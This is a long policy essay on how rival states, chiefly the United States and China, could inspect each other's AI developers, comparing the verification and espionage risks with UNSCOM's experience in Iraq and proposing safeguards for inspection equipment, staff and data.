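*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers how the United States and China might check each other. The easiest task is to find the chips. Inspectors could start at once by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none are removed.

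It is much harder to check that known chips are not carrying out a forbidden training run. A data centre could keep a register of everything its chips did, and inspectors could test the register by rerunning parts of the work. They would need the developer's code and data, and a computing centre that both sides trusted not to leak them, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". A less intrusive method is to restrict how much data can flow in and out of a group of chips, so that the chips can still run models for users but cannot take part in a large training run. Inspectors would need access to the building, but not to the code.

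Governments may also want to test each other's models for dangerous abilities. The testers would need to be sure they had the real model, and the developer would need to be sure the testers could not copy it.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check a developer's claims. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the technical checks until engineers have made substantial progress on them, whereas the methods that rely on people need little preparation. Scher and Thiergart note that physical access can often replace technology that nobody has built yet. An agreement reached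 soon would therefore depend heavily on visitors and interviews, and would resemble UNSCOM more closely than an agreement reached after years of engineering would.

Inspectors might also check how well a developer protects its weights from theft. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that governments first impose security rules and data centre audits at home, and that an International AI Agency then monitor the national systems. Belfield wrote that in 2024 no company had reached the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation. A company at that level could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but not a capable state.

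### What the proposals say about espionage

All three papers treat the theft of secrets as a problem an agreement must solve. Baker and colleagues want verification to protect models, data and code from unauthorised access, "especially theft". They warn that checks could compromise sensitive information if they are not adequately restrained. In their summary they propose limiting checks to large-scale computing, thoroughly vetting interception devices and sensors, and using technology that confirms a claim without exposing the data behind it.

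These precautions deal mainly with equipment and the scope of the checks. They would have helped against the antennas reportedly hidden in UNSCOM's camera relays, but would do less about an inspector who remembers what an engineer said and reports it to their own government.

Baker and colleagues also count national intelligence, including intercepted communications and human sources, as a separate layer of verification. They point out that a state can gather it alone, but third parties have trouble checking it. UNSCOM's experience suggests that it would be hard to keep this layer separate.

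Baker and colleagues write in a footnote to the same paper that an agreement could presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. American officials made that inference about Iraq and were wrong. A developer would want to keep rivals out of its research offices whether or not it was breaking the rules, so refusing inspectors entry to those offices would be weak evidence of cheating. Refusing to let them count chips would be much more suspicious.

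Belfield models AI inspection mainly on nuclear inspection. The comparison fits data centres, which are large, expensive and hard to hide, but fits the rest of a developer's work less well because most of what a rival would want to know is not in the hardware.

### What an inspector could learn

| Secret | How an inspector might come across it | Could it leave in someone's memory? |
|---|---|---|
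| Model weights | Testing a model, or attaching devices to the chips that run it | No |
| Training methods | Code, records of training runs, interviews | Often |
| Security arrangements | Checking how the developer protects its weights | Mostly |
| Staff worth recruiting | Interviews, work records | Yes |
| Work for military and intelligence customers | Records of who uses the models | In part |
| Dangerous discoveries made by models | Watching tests before release | Often |

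The weights are the most valuable single item, but an inspector could not memorise billions of numbers. A thief would need a device or a network connection, so equipment is the main danger. Among other measures, Baker and colleagues propose a device that intercepts traffic between AI chips. If one government secretly altered it, somebody else could collect the data while the inspectors used the device honestly.

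An audit of a developer's security has to find weak points that a thief could exploit. It could also expose state secrets. Belfield expects companies aiming for the highest security levels to need help from their own country's intelligence services, so a foreign auditor might see how those services defend a network.

Inspection can also expose staff to recruitment by intelligence services. An inspector who interviews engineers learns who understands which part of the work, and perhaps who is unhappy. A whistleblower programme deliberately gives employees a private channel to a foreign or international body, and a recruiter would value the same channel. The lists of Iraqi scientists that Saddam Hussein complained about in 2003 were lawful, but a hostile service could still have used them.

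Even an audit that only counts computing can reveal a lot about a company's research. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log all its computing work and publish the share that goes to making models more capable. The published shares would reveal little, but the sample log also has columns for the user, the type of chip, the model and the data. Its entries name a training program, a data mixture and what appears to be a preview of the next model. Anyone who audits the log would see which experiments got the most chips and who ran them.

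Some developers also sell to defence and intelligence agencies. The sample log records each customer's account code and how much text the model processed for them. If an inspector could link a code to a defence ministry, a sudden rise in the ministry's use might be informative, even though the log contains none of the ministry's questions.

### Why methods matter more than chip counts

A rival that learns how many chips a developer has knows roughly how strong the developer is, but that number doesn't help the rival train a better model. Learning a better training method would help, because the rival could then get more out of the chips it already owns.

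According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), recent growth in what models can do has come mostly from algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in how developers train them. Jared Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Radar Digital's account of his article, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set performance records, used fewer than 10²⁶ computing operations in training.

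That number matters because 10²⁶ had become a standard threshold for extra government scrutiny of a model, as Belfield noted in 2024. An inspectorate that looked only for training runs above that threshold would have missed most of Anthropic's models of 2026. Belfield conceded that his proposals would be "much less motivating" if algorithms improved significantly.

Researchers disagree about how fast methods are improving. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, 100,000 chips using this year's methods could do what would have taken 600,000 of the same chips with last year's. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the computing needed to match an ability some model already has falls 16- to 60-fold each year. The higher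 estimate tracks the most efficient models, covers only 2023 to 2025, and includes training done after a model's first, general stage.

Neither figure measures the value of what one spy could steal. Developers also learn from published research and each other's products, so a stolen method may save a rival only the months it would have needed to find the method on its own. But at Epoch AI's rate, a six-month lead is equivalent to having about two and a half times as many chips.

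An inspector could not memorize a developer's training data, but could remember where it came from and how the developer filtered it, and those details may be much of the secret. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using each year's public recipes and public data from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, while better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. The experiment covered only the first stage of training, at about a ten-millionth of the scale of a 10²⁶ run, so the proportions may be different inside a leading developer.

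The later stage of training, reinforcement learning, also matters. In this stage, a model practises tasks and the developer's software rewards good results. Radar Digital gives the example of three successive versions of one Claude model, which were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of general ability. An inspector who saw the tasks and rewards would learn things that counting chips or measuring the first stage could not show.

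Ekéus expected fake experts to stand out, but at an AI developer real experts are the greater worry, because only a specialist would understand what was worth remembering. An inspector skilled enough to recognise a disguised training run can also recognise a useful technique.

Anthropic's dealings with an outside evaluator show that a developer guards most closely the information that could help its competitors. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had already seen this evidence, so Anthropic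 was limiting publication, not access. Anthropic could not show the same evidence to a rival government's inspector on those terms, because the inspector would be the person it was trying to keep the evidence from.

Algorithmic progress therefore makes inspection harder. Chip counts become a less reliable guide to what a developer can build, so inspectors need to look at the training itself, where they can also learn the most. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, proving compliance requires more access than before, but less access is safe to grant.

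Chip counts still have some use despite the change. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called Kaplan's figures "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring computing. A commenter replied that the figures covered most of Anthropic's models but not necessarily the strongest ones, and that the effect on such agreements depends on how much computing the dangerous abilities require. If those abilities still require very large training runs, inspectors can rule out the worst violations by inspecting the data centre, without reading any code.

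### A state secret inside a private company

In late 2026 two American developers held information of the kind that intelligence services normally keep. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately discovered weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and published neither their methods nor the exact dates of the discoveries.

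Three US agencies, including the NSA, had announced three days earlier that AI companies had reported discoveries affecting encryption "currently in use". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but that the NSA urged operators of the government's most sensitive military and classified networks to speed up their move to newer encryption.

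A foreign inspector at either company that autumn might have learned of the weaknesses before the public did. Even a short remark could have been useful, because a government that knows which system is weak can direct its own mathematicians to it.

The companies made the discoveries while testing models before release. Baker and colleagues give such tests as an example of what an agreement might require. Inspectors would want to see the tests done properly, so they would have seen the secrets as the tests produced them. Iraq knew in advance which buildings Saddam slept in, but a developer cannot list its sensitive tests beforehand because nobody knows what a new model will find.

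This secret will lose its value. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing the weak encryption in their own systems in the first half of 2027, and they pointed out that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research. A rival might find the same flaws on its own. But the next model may find others, so the problem would return with each round of tests.

### How the position differs from Iraq's

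Iraq accepted inspection after losing a war, and it could not bargain over the terms of Resolution 687. The United States and China can refuse to sign an agreement, and each can veto anything the UN Security Council tries to impose. This freedom makes an agreement less likely, but it also makes obstruction less likely if they do sign, because neither would agree to access it already considered intolerable.

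Weaker states would be closer to Iraq's position. Belfield suggests that only countries whose regulation meets the international agency's standards should be able to import the most advanced chips. A government that needed those chips might admit inspectors it did not trust, then dispute their access when they arrived. Like Saddam's ministers, it would also want to know whether it would get what it had been promised.

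Two AI powers would probably inspect each other, whereas Iraq had no inspectors in the United States. Reciprocity makes inspection easier to accept, because each side would write the rules knowing that they applied to its own laboratories, and could respond to abuse by expelling the other's inspectors. The INF Treaty worked this way, but both sides had similar missiles and already knew how to build them. If one country's developers are well ahead in training methods, equal access will mostly benefit the other country. The leader then has reason to let inspectors do no more than count chips, and the follower to ask for more access.

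Private ownership, which Coe and Vaynman expect to make inspection less revealing, has mixed effects here. Developers are used to outsiders, whereas UNSCOM found no Iraqi security office that wanted them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to give evaluators from several independent organisations access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessment teams.

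But the company chooses these evaluators, and it does not extend the same openness to competitors. Kaplan observed that laboratories rarely share even the data on how well their models predict text. A private developer has to worry about domestic competitors as well as foreign governments, so an inspector's report could harm it even if it never reached a hostile intelligence service. A government might agree to inspections that the company then resists. Private ownership probably makes visits to data centres easier and visits to research offices harder. These effects would shrink if governments took over the leading projects, as Scher and Thiergart expect them to do to some degree.

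The largest difference is in what the host stands to lose. Nothing the Security Council offered could have made up for Saddam's death, whereas a developer that loses a training method loses money and part of its lead. Governments can weigh such losses against the benefits of an agreement, and can even compensate developers for them, so this difference strongly favours accepting inspection.

It has less force if leaders come to believe that AI will decide who wins a war. They would then see a leaked method as a threat to the state, and might guard a laboratory as fiercely as Iraq guarded a palace. Some of the losses would also be harder to repair than Iraq's. Saddam could sleep somewhere else and his guards could change their radio frequencies, but a developer cannot take back copied weights. A leaked training method falls in between, because a rival cannot unlearn it but it may be out of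 date within a year or two at the present rate of progress.

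## How would rival states be likely to treat foreign inspectors of AI developers?

Iraq formally accepted inspection in 1991 and mostly resisted later, when inspectors tried to enter particular buildings. A strong state can refuse earlier, during negotiations, and this is the main difference to account for when applying the Iraqi case to AI. Between the United States and China, most resistance would appear in the terms of an agreement, such as rooms that inspectors may not enter or a right for the host to reject particular inspectors. Resistance might also prevent any agreement.

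No government has yet sent inspectors into a rival state's AI developer, so predictions have to rely on the Iraq case and on how the United States and China have acted in related areas, such as chips and access to models.

### What Washington and Beijing have negotiated

After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, China announced that the two governments would hold talks on AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* noted that Washington had issued no matching statement, and predicted that worries about access, verification and security would make the talks fragile. In July the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American policy institute, recommended "limited and strategic" sharing of information about emerging threats and of ways to detect dangerous abilities in models.

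The talks have stayed within those limits. On 20 September Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, proposed that the two countries warn each other about AI incidents. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), the two sides kept American controls on chip exports out of the discussion. Within a week they had agreed on a warning channel and a regular dialogue, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The two governments' announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), are almost identical apart from that name. Both promise to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and to set up the channel. In mid-November, EconoTimes (2026) reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* that neither side had said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

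Bessent also expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At their next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI.

Neither the September announcements nor Bessent's reported remarks mention inspectors. This is only weak evidence that strong states refuse inspectors during negotiation, because there is no public sign that either side asked for them and was refused. A simpler explanation is that the leaders do not yet want limits that would need inspecting. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

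Researchers outside government have gone further. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and other Chinese and Western researchers (2026) discuss how each country could turn its promises about AI into claims the other can check. They admit that some methods are more mature than others and that nobody has yet identified arrangements both governments would accept.

### American auditors in foreign data centres

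The official plan closest to on-site inspection is the Chip Security Act, an American bill against chip smuggling. It would require a way to check that exported AI chips stay where the US government has allowed them to go. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three options: inspections of the building, written assurances from companies, and signals by which a chip reports its location.

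The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 allows "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the customer's site (quoted in Rehman 2026). In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman objects that audits must be random or come at very short notice, or the customer can move the chips first. The IAEA made this mistake in Iraq in 1991, when it announced its visits a day or two ahead. In November, Congress was still deciding whether to put the bill into the annual defence act. Even if it passes, the Commerce Department will choose which of the bill's methods to use and may never send anyone.

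If auditors do go, many of their hosts will be countries that need American chips and have little say over the terms, so disputes over access are more likely there than in China. Those countries would have less to hide from a chip count than Iraq had from a search of its security offices. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a scheme that would let them avoid visitors altogether, with American officials or approved auditors inspecting a site over a live video link. The paper warns that a company could replace the camera feed with an AI-generated one.

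*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that Beijing denounced this bill and two related ones in July. China opposes the chip controls themselves, so its protest is poor evidence of what it thinks about inspectors.

### Six predictions

The predictions in the table are inferences from the Iraqi case, not findings of the works cited. They assume that two rival states have agreed to some form of on-site inspection of AI developers. The percentages are rough judgements.

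| Prediction | Confidence | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The host treats the rival's nationals as intelligence officers and demands a veto over names | 95% | A host admits a rival's experts to a research office with no right to reject them |
| The host refuses or takes apart equipment that the rival brings | 85% | A host lets the rival install a sealed device beside its AI chips |
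| The host obstructs most where AI work touches military or intelligence bodies, whether or not it is cheating | 75% | Most refusals concern ordinary commercial work |
| The other side reads obstruction as guilt | 70% | After a refusal, the inspecting government accepts a security explanation and agrees to another way of checking |
| Intelligence agencies use the access despite their diplomats' promises | 85% | Archives or former officials later show that the agencies stayed away |
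| If spying comes to light while the inspectorate is already in political trouble, the inspectorate does not recover | 60% | The same body is back at work within a year |

#### The host suspects the inspectors

Iraq ordered UNSCOM's American staff out in November 1997, and two months later it blocked Ritter's team for having too many Americans and Britons. A state hosting inspections of its AI developers would have better grounds for suspicion, since any competent inspector could remember a useful training method. It would want inspectors' names well in advance, and would probably reject anyone who had worked for an intelligence service and perhaps anyone who had worked for a competing developer. The United States and the Soviet Union both kept the right to reject inspectors under the INF Treaty, and neither Washington nor Beijing seems likely to accept AI inspections without it.

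American conduct in June 2026 supports the same conclusion. The Trump administration ordered Anthropic to prevent foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company took both offline to comply, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Egan, a former legal adviser at the State Department, described the order as "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

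The US government blocked foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models because officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*), not because it feared inspectors. The order lasted only a few weeks, and the models returned on 1 July. But during that time it barred foreigners of any nationality from using a product already on sale, and an inspector would ask to see far more than a customer does.

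Governments can work with foreign evaluators from friendly countries. Belfield described a network of government AI safety institutes that the United States, Britain, eight other countries and the EU had formed, and expected these institutes to do much of the testing of new models. China was not a member, though it had committed to founding its own institute.

#### The host distrusts the equipment

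Iraq opposed the U-2 flights from 1992 until just before the 2003 invasion, but it tolerated UNSCOM's cameras for years. American technicians had reportedly hidden antennas in the relays that served those cameras, and any government that knows this will want to open whatever equipment an inspector brings. At an AI developer, that equipment could be a power meter, a device that records traffic between chips, or a feature inside the chips.

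Chinese regulators have already shown how they react to the last of these. In April 2025 the US Commerce Department banned Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, from selling China the H20, a chip it had designed for the Chinese market. In May, members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which included location tracking. The department later lifted the ban, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the aim was to keep China "addicted" to American technology.

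On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over what it called "backdoor safety risks". According to Fortune (2025), the regulator was concerned that someone could track the H20 or switch it off from abroad, and it told the company to explain and submit documents. Quartz's *China questions Nvidia over fears of security risks with its H20 chip* reported that the regulator pointed to the American bill, and Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) mentioned the lawmakers who wanted "tracking and positioning" in exported chips. Chinese officials were treating a feature that American politicians had proposed, in a bill that had not passed, as a reason to suspect chips already on the market.

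Nvidia replied in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign paper in favour of the bill, quotes a clause that bars reading the law as requiring a kill switch. Neither assurance could settle the matter for Beijing, because people can sincerely deny a hidden device they don't know about. UNSCOM's leaders also said they knew nothing of any antennas in their relays, and they may have been sincere.

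Yet China acted as though it could tolerate the risk. In January 2026 it allowed three of its largest technology companies to buy the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip, according to a Reuters report cited in a Washington Examiner photo caption. Reuters' sources said Beijing was weighing its need for AI against its wish to develop Chinese chips. That wish could also explain the summons, since a security scare about American chips helps their Chinese competitors. By November, Bessent was complaining that Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s.

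The episode therefore supports the prediction only in part. China accepted suspect hardware when it badly needed it for its own work. A monitoring device would report on a developer without helping its work, so the host would have less reason to take the risk. Scher and Thiergart likewise assume that states will not trust hardware made by a rival.

#### Military and intelligence work

Iraq obstructed visits almost exclusively at palaces, security offices and similar places, although it probably had no banned weapons there. Similarly, a government with an AI industry might let inspectors walk through a commercial data centre but keep them out of the halls that serve its defence ministry. It might also remove military customers from the records it shows them.

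The boundary would be harder to draw than in Iraq, where the most sensitive work was mostly done in separate buildings. One AI model can serve banks and armies from the same data centre. Bessent has accused Chinese models of taking part in cyberattacks, and a test of an ordinary commercial model might reveal an attack that an intelligence service wants to keep. Such tests revealed the encryption weaknesses of 2026. A host might therefore have to close a room to inspectors for a week, and they would be unable to see why.

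Confidence is lower here because developers also have commercial secrets to protect, which could spread the refusals more evenly than in Iraq.

The Shenzhen agreement on military AI is at least consistent with the prediction. To check that a human takes part in every major military decision, a foreign inspector would have to see how an army gives its orders. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) mentions "other safeguards" in the agreement but no means of checking it. Both leaders were willing to make a promise about the field where they would find inspection hardest to accept, perhaps partly because nobody proposed inspections.

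#### The other side assumes guilt

Between 1997 and 2002, American intelligence agencies concluded three times, with almost no direct evidence, that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons. If a Chinese developer refused to show an American inspector the code for a large training run, analysts in Washington would have to decide whether it was hiding a forbidden model or just a training method. Warning of cheating would be safer for their careers, since a missed violation looks worse afterwards than a false alarm.

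No state has yet refused foreign inspection of its AI developers, so recent conduct offers only hints of how states would respond. The Chinese regulator asked Nvidia for proof that its H20 chips were safe, but a company can hardly prove that a chip contains no hidden function.

Another hint comes from the autumn of 2026, when the *New York Times* reported on a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a businesswoman whom American security services suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless", and Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe that company or national secrets had leaked. Around the same time, some Americans linked local protests against data centres to Chinese influence campaigns. *Espionage, AI, and the Risks of Strategic Overreaction* (2026), by two analysts at CSET, Georgetown University's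 technology policy centre, cautioned that these episodes were not evidence of a coordinated Chinese campaign.

Reciprocal inspections should make governments less likely than they were over Iraq to mistake restricted access for guilt. During the INF talks, American officials had to imagine Soviet inspectors at American factories, but most never had to imagine an Iraqi inspector in the White House. A government that keeps inspectors out of some of its own sites knows that an innocent host can have reasons to do the same.

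A treaty between strong states could also make a refusal of access better evidence of a violation than Iraq's refusals were. A host that has already negotiated an exemption for every place it considers too sensitive has less excuse for closing a room that isn't on the list. It could still claim that the room contains a sensitive discovery that nobody foresaw during the negotiations, and inspectors would have trouble telling whether that was true.

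#### Intelligence agencies use the access

US officials admitted in 1999 that the United States had kept for itself some of what it intercepted with UNSCOM's help. The simplest way for an intelligence service to exploit an inspection of an AI developer would be to ask a returning inspector which engineers seemed to matter most and what the developer's team was excited about. A more ambitious service could place its own technician on the inspection team or alter a sensor.

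Under several proposals for AI agreements, intelligence agencies would help with verification. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, have drafted an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict AI training and dangerous research. The agreement provides for inspections of suspected sites and the use of national intelligence.

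*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a system that would enforce such agreements through the chips. Its designers still expect government agencies to look for cheating, for example by watching a rival's AI researchers for changes in behaviour that suggest a secret project, and they welcome this as an additional layer of defence.

An agency already following a rival's researchers for this purpose would find an inspector's notes on them very useful. The proposals show that agencies would have a legitimate reason to work on the inspectors' targets, as the CIA did in Iraq, but not that they would break a promise to leave the inspectors alone.

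The estimate is not higher because an agency might decide against using inspectors to spy if it feared losing a treaty that gave its government a lot of information, or if the rival could retaliate against inspectors from the agency's own country. The prediction is also hard to test, because a successful operation stays secret. The American operations in Iraq became public only because officials talked to reporters, so years without a scandal would not be strong evidence that agencies had kept their word.

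#### An exposure during a crisis

UNSCOM's inspectors had already left Iraq when newspapers revealed the spying, but the revelations ended what chance they had of returning. In an AI equivalent, two governments might be arguing over access to a data centre when a newspaper reports that an inspector has passed a training method to their own country's intelligence service. The host could then stop all visits, and governments that had been urging it to cooperate would find the inspectors harder to defend.

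This is the least certain of the six predictions because it rests on a single inspectorate that would probably have failed anyway. Recent events also suggest that a spying scandal does limited damage when leaders want to keep talking. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen less than two weeks after the allegations about Nvidia's chief executive appeared, and Bessent said the subject did not come up. But three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to AI chips, including chips that Chinese users rent in data centres abroad.

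The comparison is limited because the allegations did not involve anyone China had sent to America under an agreement. A host would find spying harder to ignore if it had agreed to let the spy in.

### Would both sides put up with some spying?

An agreement might survive even if all six predictions came true. Governments sign treaties with countries that spy on them, and they keep dealing with those countries after catching the spies. Coe and Vaynman's model allows for this too, because two governments can accept more leakage the more they fear the alternative to a deal.

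Some people in the industry think the alternative to verification is frightening enough to justify it. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* says that on 28 July 2026 leading figures from the major developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Amodo argues that verification technology would let both countries slow down without "having to naively trust one another". If the technology works as its supporters hope, inspectors would also see less.

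An early agreement would still need people on site. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building the checks into chips, on the view that current methods require so much openness that they could compromise national security and speed the transfer of technology between rivals.

It is also unclear how much the governments share the industry's fears. Bessent called American labs' technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which is an argument for staying ahead. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) describes a middle path for American chip policy as more likely than either a transactional approach to China or strict enforcement of the controls. On that path, Washington might want a limited deal with Beijing but be unwilling to grant much access in return.

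### Do inspectors add much to existing espionage?

The United States and China already spy on each other, and each may do it so well that inspectors would make little difference. This argument has two versions with opposite consequences.

In one version, inspectors add little *danger*. If Chinese intelligence can already get an American developer's secrets through hackers and employees, the developer loses little by letting in a few escorted visitors. A House committee heard testimony in June 2026 that decades of technology theft had strengthened Beijing (Magnier, 2026, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*). The weak security that Belfield described in 2024 makes it plausible that a capable state could get in.

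This is probably partly true, but the thieves cannot have taken everything that matters. Bessent still thinks China is probably "many years behind" in building its own chips. An inspector could also explain things that stolen files don't show, such as which of a hundred experiments the engineers thought had worked. If developers improve their security, inspectors will account for more of the remaining danger.

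Unlike a hacker, an inspector also needs a permit signed by an official, who can expect the blame if secrets leak. My guess is that governments will therefore worry about inspectors more than the added risk justifies.

In the other version, inspectors add little *information*. If American intelligence already knows what Chinese developers are training, Washington can check an agreement without asking for visits, which would avoid most of the trouble described in the six predictions. But American agencies missed most of Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991, even though it was large and physical.

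A secret training run may be harder to find. Scher and Thiergart expect that hidden data centres could be difficult to detect, partly because developers are learning to spread one run across many sites. They would rather track chips from the factory, which for now still requires visits to data centres. Spies could help find undeclared chips, but they would be less useful for convincing a sceptical third country that a rival had cheated, because their government would have to reveal how it knew.

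## Which safeguards answer the ways UNSCOM was misused?

Any AI agreement that sends people into data centres will need rules to stop them from spying. UNSCOM was open to abuse in four ways. Governments lent it staff who still worked for them, and American technicians reportedly hid antennas in its equipment. The NSA decoded UNSCOM's intercepts and chose what to pass on. The search for weapons also gave inspectors access to much that was unrelated to weapons.

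The table matches a safeguard to each of these problems and judges whether it would have stopped the three intercept operations.

| Safeguard | Portable scanners | Automated boxes | Antennas in the camera relays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inspectorate employs its own staff | No | Partly | Possibly |
| The host examines all equipment | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| The inspectorate analyses its own data | It would have kept recordings from governments | Yes | No |
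| Instruments give only a yes or no | Yes, by ruling out open-ended recording | Yes, for the same reason | No |

### Staff with two employers

UNMOVIC hired and paid its own inspectors. In Arms Control Today's *Shifting Priorities* (2000), Ekéus explained that UNSCOM had borrowed staff because the Security Council did not want to create a permanent bureaucracy. He added that the borrowed staff had "exactly the same obligations" under their contracts as other UN field staff. So a UN contract alone does not solve the problem, and it matters more who pays inspectors and who decides their next job.

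Direct employment would not have prevented the scanner operation, which Ekéus had approved. It would have kept out the American officer who reportedly entered Iraq as an inspector to install a box, but a UN employee could have installed it if the chairman had agreed. It might have stopped the antennas, because the US government had lent UNSCOM the technicians who ran the camera system. To get the same access through a directly employed team, an intelligence service would have had to recruit a UN employee or get its own officer hired.

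An AI inspectorate would find it hard to recruit people with no ties to the developers. Baker and colleagues counted 287 people whom OpenAI credited with work on GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, and 1,254 whom Google credited with work on Gemini. More people have such experience now, but most have worked for a developer and many would expect to return to one. The inspectorate would need to offer long contracts and good pay, and to require inspectors to wait before joining a developer or a government.

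### Equipment with a hidden function

The host needs to check that an inspector's device is not collecting secrets, which arms control specialists call *certification*, and the inspector needs to check that the host has not rigged it, which they call *authentication*. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) points out that a host who has a device open on the bench has a prime opportunity to tamper with it. Under New START, inspectors sent copies of their equipment 30 days ahead. The host could examine the equipment for eight hours and partly take it apart while the inspectors watched, and the host stored it between visits.

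Spare copies of an instrument make both checks safer. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) suggests that the inspecting side supply several copies. The host takes apart all but two, and the two sides use the remaining pair interchangeably. If the inspecting side supplied ten copies and had rigged one, the host would have a four in five chance of opening the rigged one. The instruments should stay on site afterwards so that nobody can take home what they recorded.

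If Iraqi engineers had been able to take apart spare camera relays, they would probably have found the antennas. But one examination would not have been enough, because technicians could have added antennas later, during maintenance, and CBS News reported that American agents had also rigged UNSCOM's office space. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes how nuclear inspectors protect their equipment with seals that show tampering and test it with materials with known properties.

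The same right of examination would have ended both radio operations, because Iraq would never have knowingly admitted a scanner. UNSCOM would then have lost a method that its chairman thought it needed. An AI agreement could avoid this conflict by listing every permitted device in advance.

Baker and colleagues recommend that all parties use the same simple, published design for monitoring devices and perhaps develop it together. The host would oversee manufacturing, scan the devices, take a random sample apart and physically limit how much data they could send.

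Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device with no processor that both sides have to trust. It would sit on the cables between an AI data centre and the outside world and work as follows:

1. The device turns the traffic into *hashes*, short codes that change if the data change but do not reveal the data.
2. It sends only the hashes to the inspectors. An optical splitter, which divides the light in a fibre without any electronics, gives the host an identical copy.
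3. The host recalculates the hashes and confirms that nothing else went down the line.
4. The inspectors later pick hashes at random. The host must supply the original data to a secure facility, where computers rerun the work and check that it matches.

If a host had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of catching at least one of the false records. The splitter would not reveal a radio transmitter hidden in the casing, though, so the host would still want to take spare devices apart.

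### Data that one government decodes

To keep one government from filtering the data, the inspectorate would have to hold the raw data, analyse them itself and give all parties the same results. Partly for this reason, Amorim's panel wanted the UN to expand its own scientific analysis.

This safeguard would have prevented the 1998 arrangement, in which the boxes sent everything to Washington. It would also have kept the earlier scanner recordings away from three governments. But the Iraqis used coded radio traffic, and the UN had no codebreakers to match the NSA or Israel's Unit 8200, so UNSCOM's realistic alternative was probably to stop intercepting. The safeguard would not have affected the antennas, whose recordings never passed through UNSCOM.

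Independent analysis is more practical at an AI developer, because an agreement can require the developer to hand over readable data. Baker and colleagues propose "trusted clusters", small computing centres that both sides guard. The inspectors would supply, secure and operate the computers. The host would control the exits, supervise the operators, block radio signals and limit how much information left the building.

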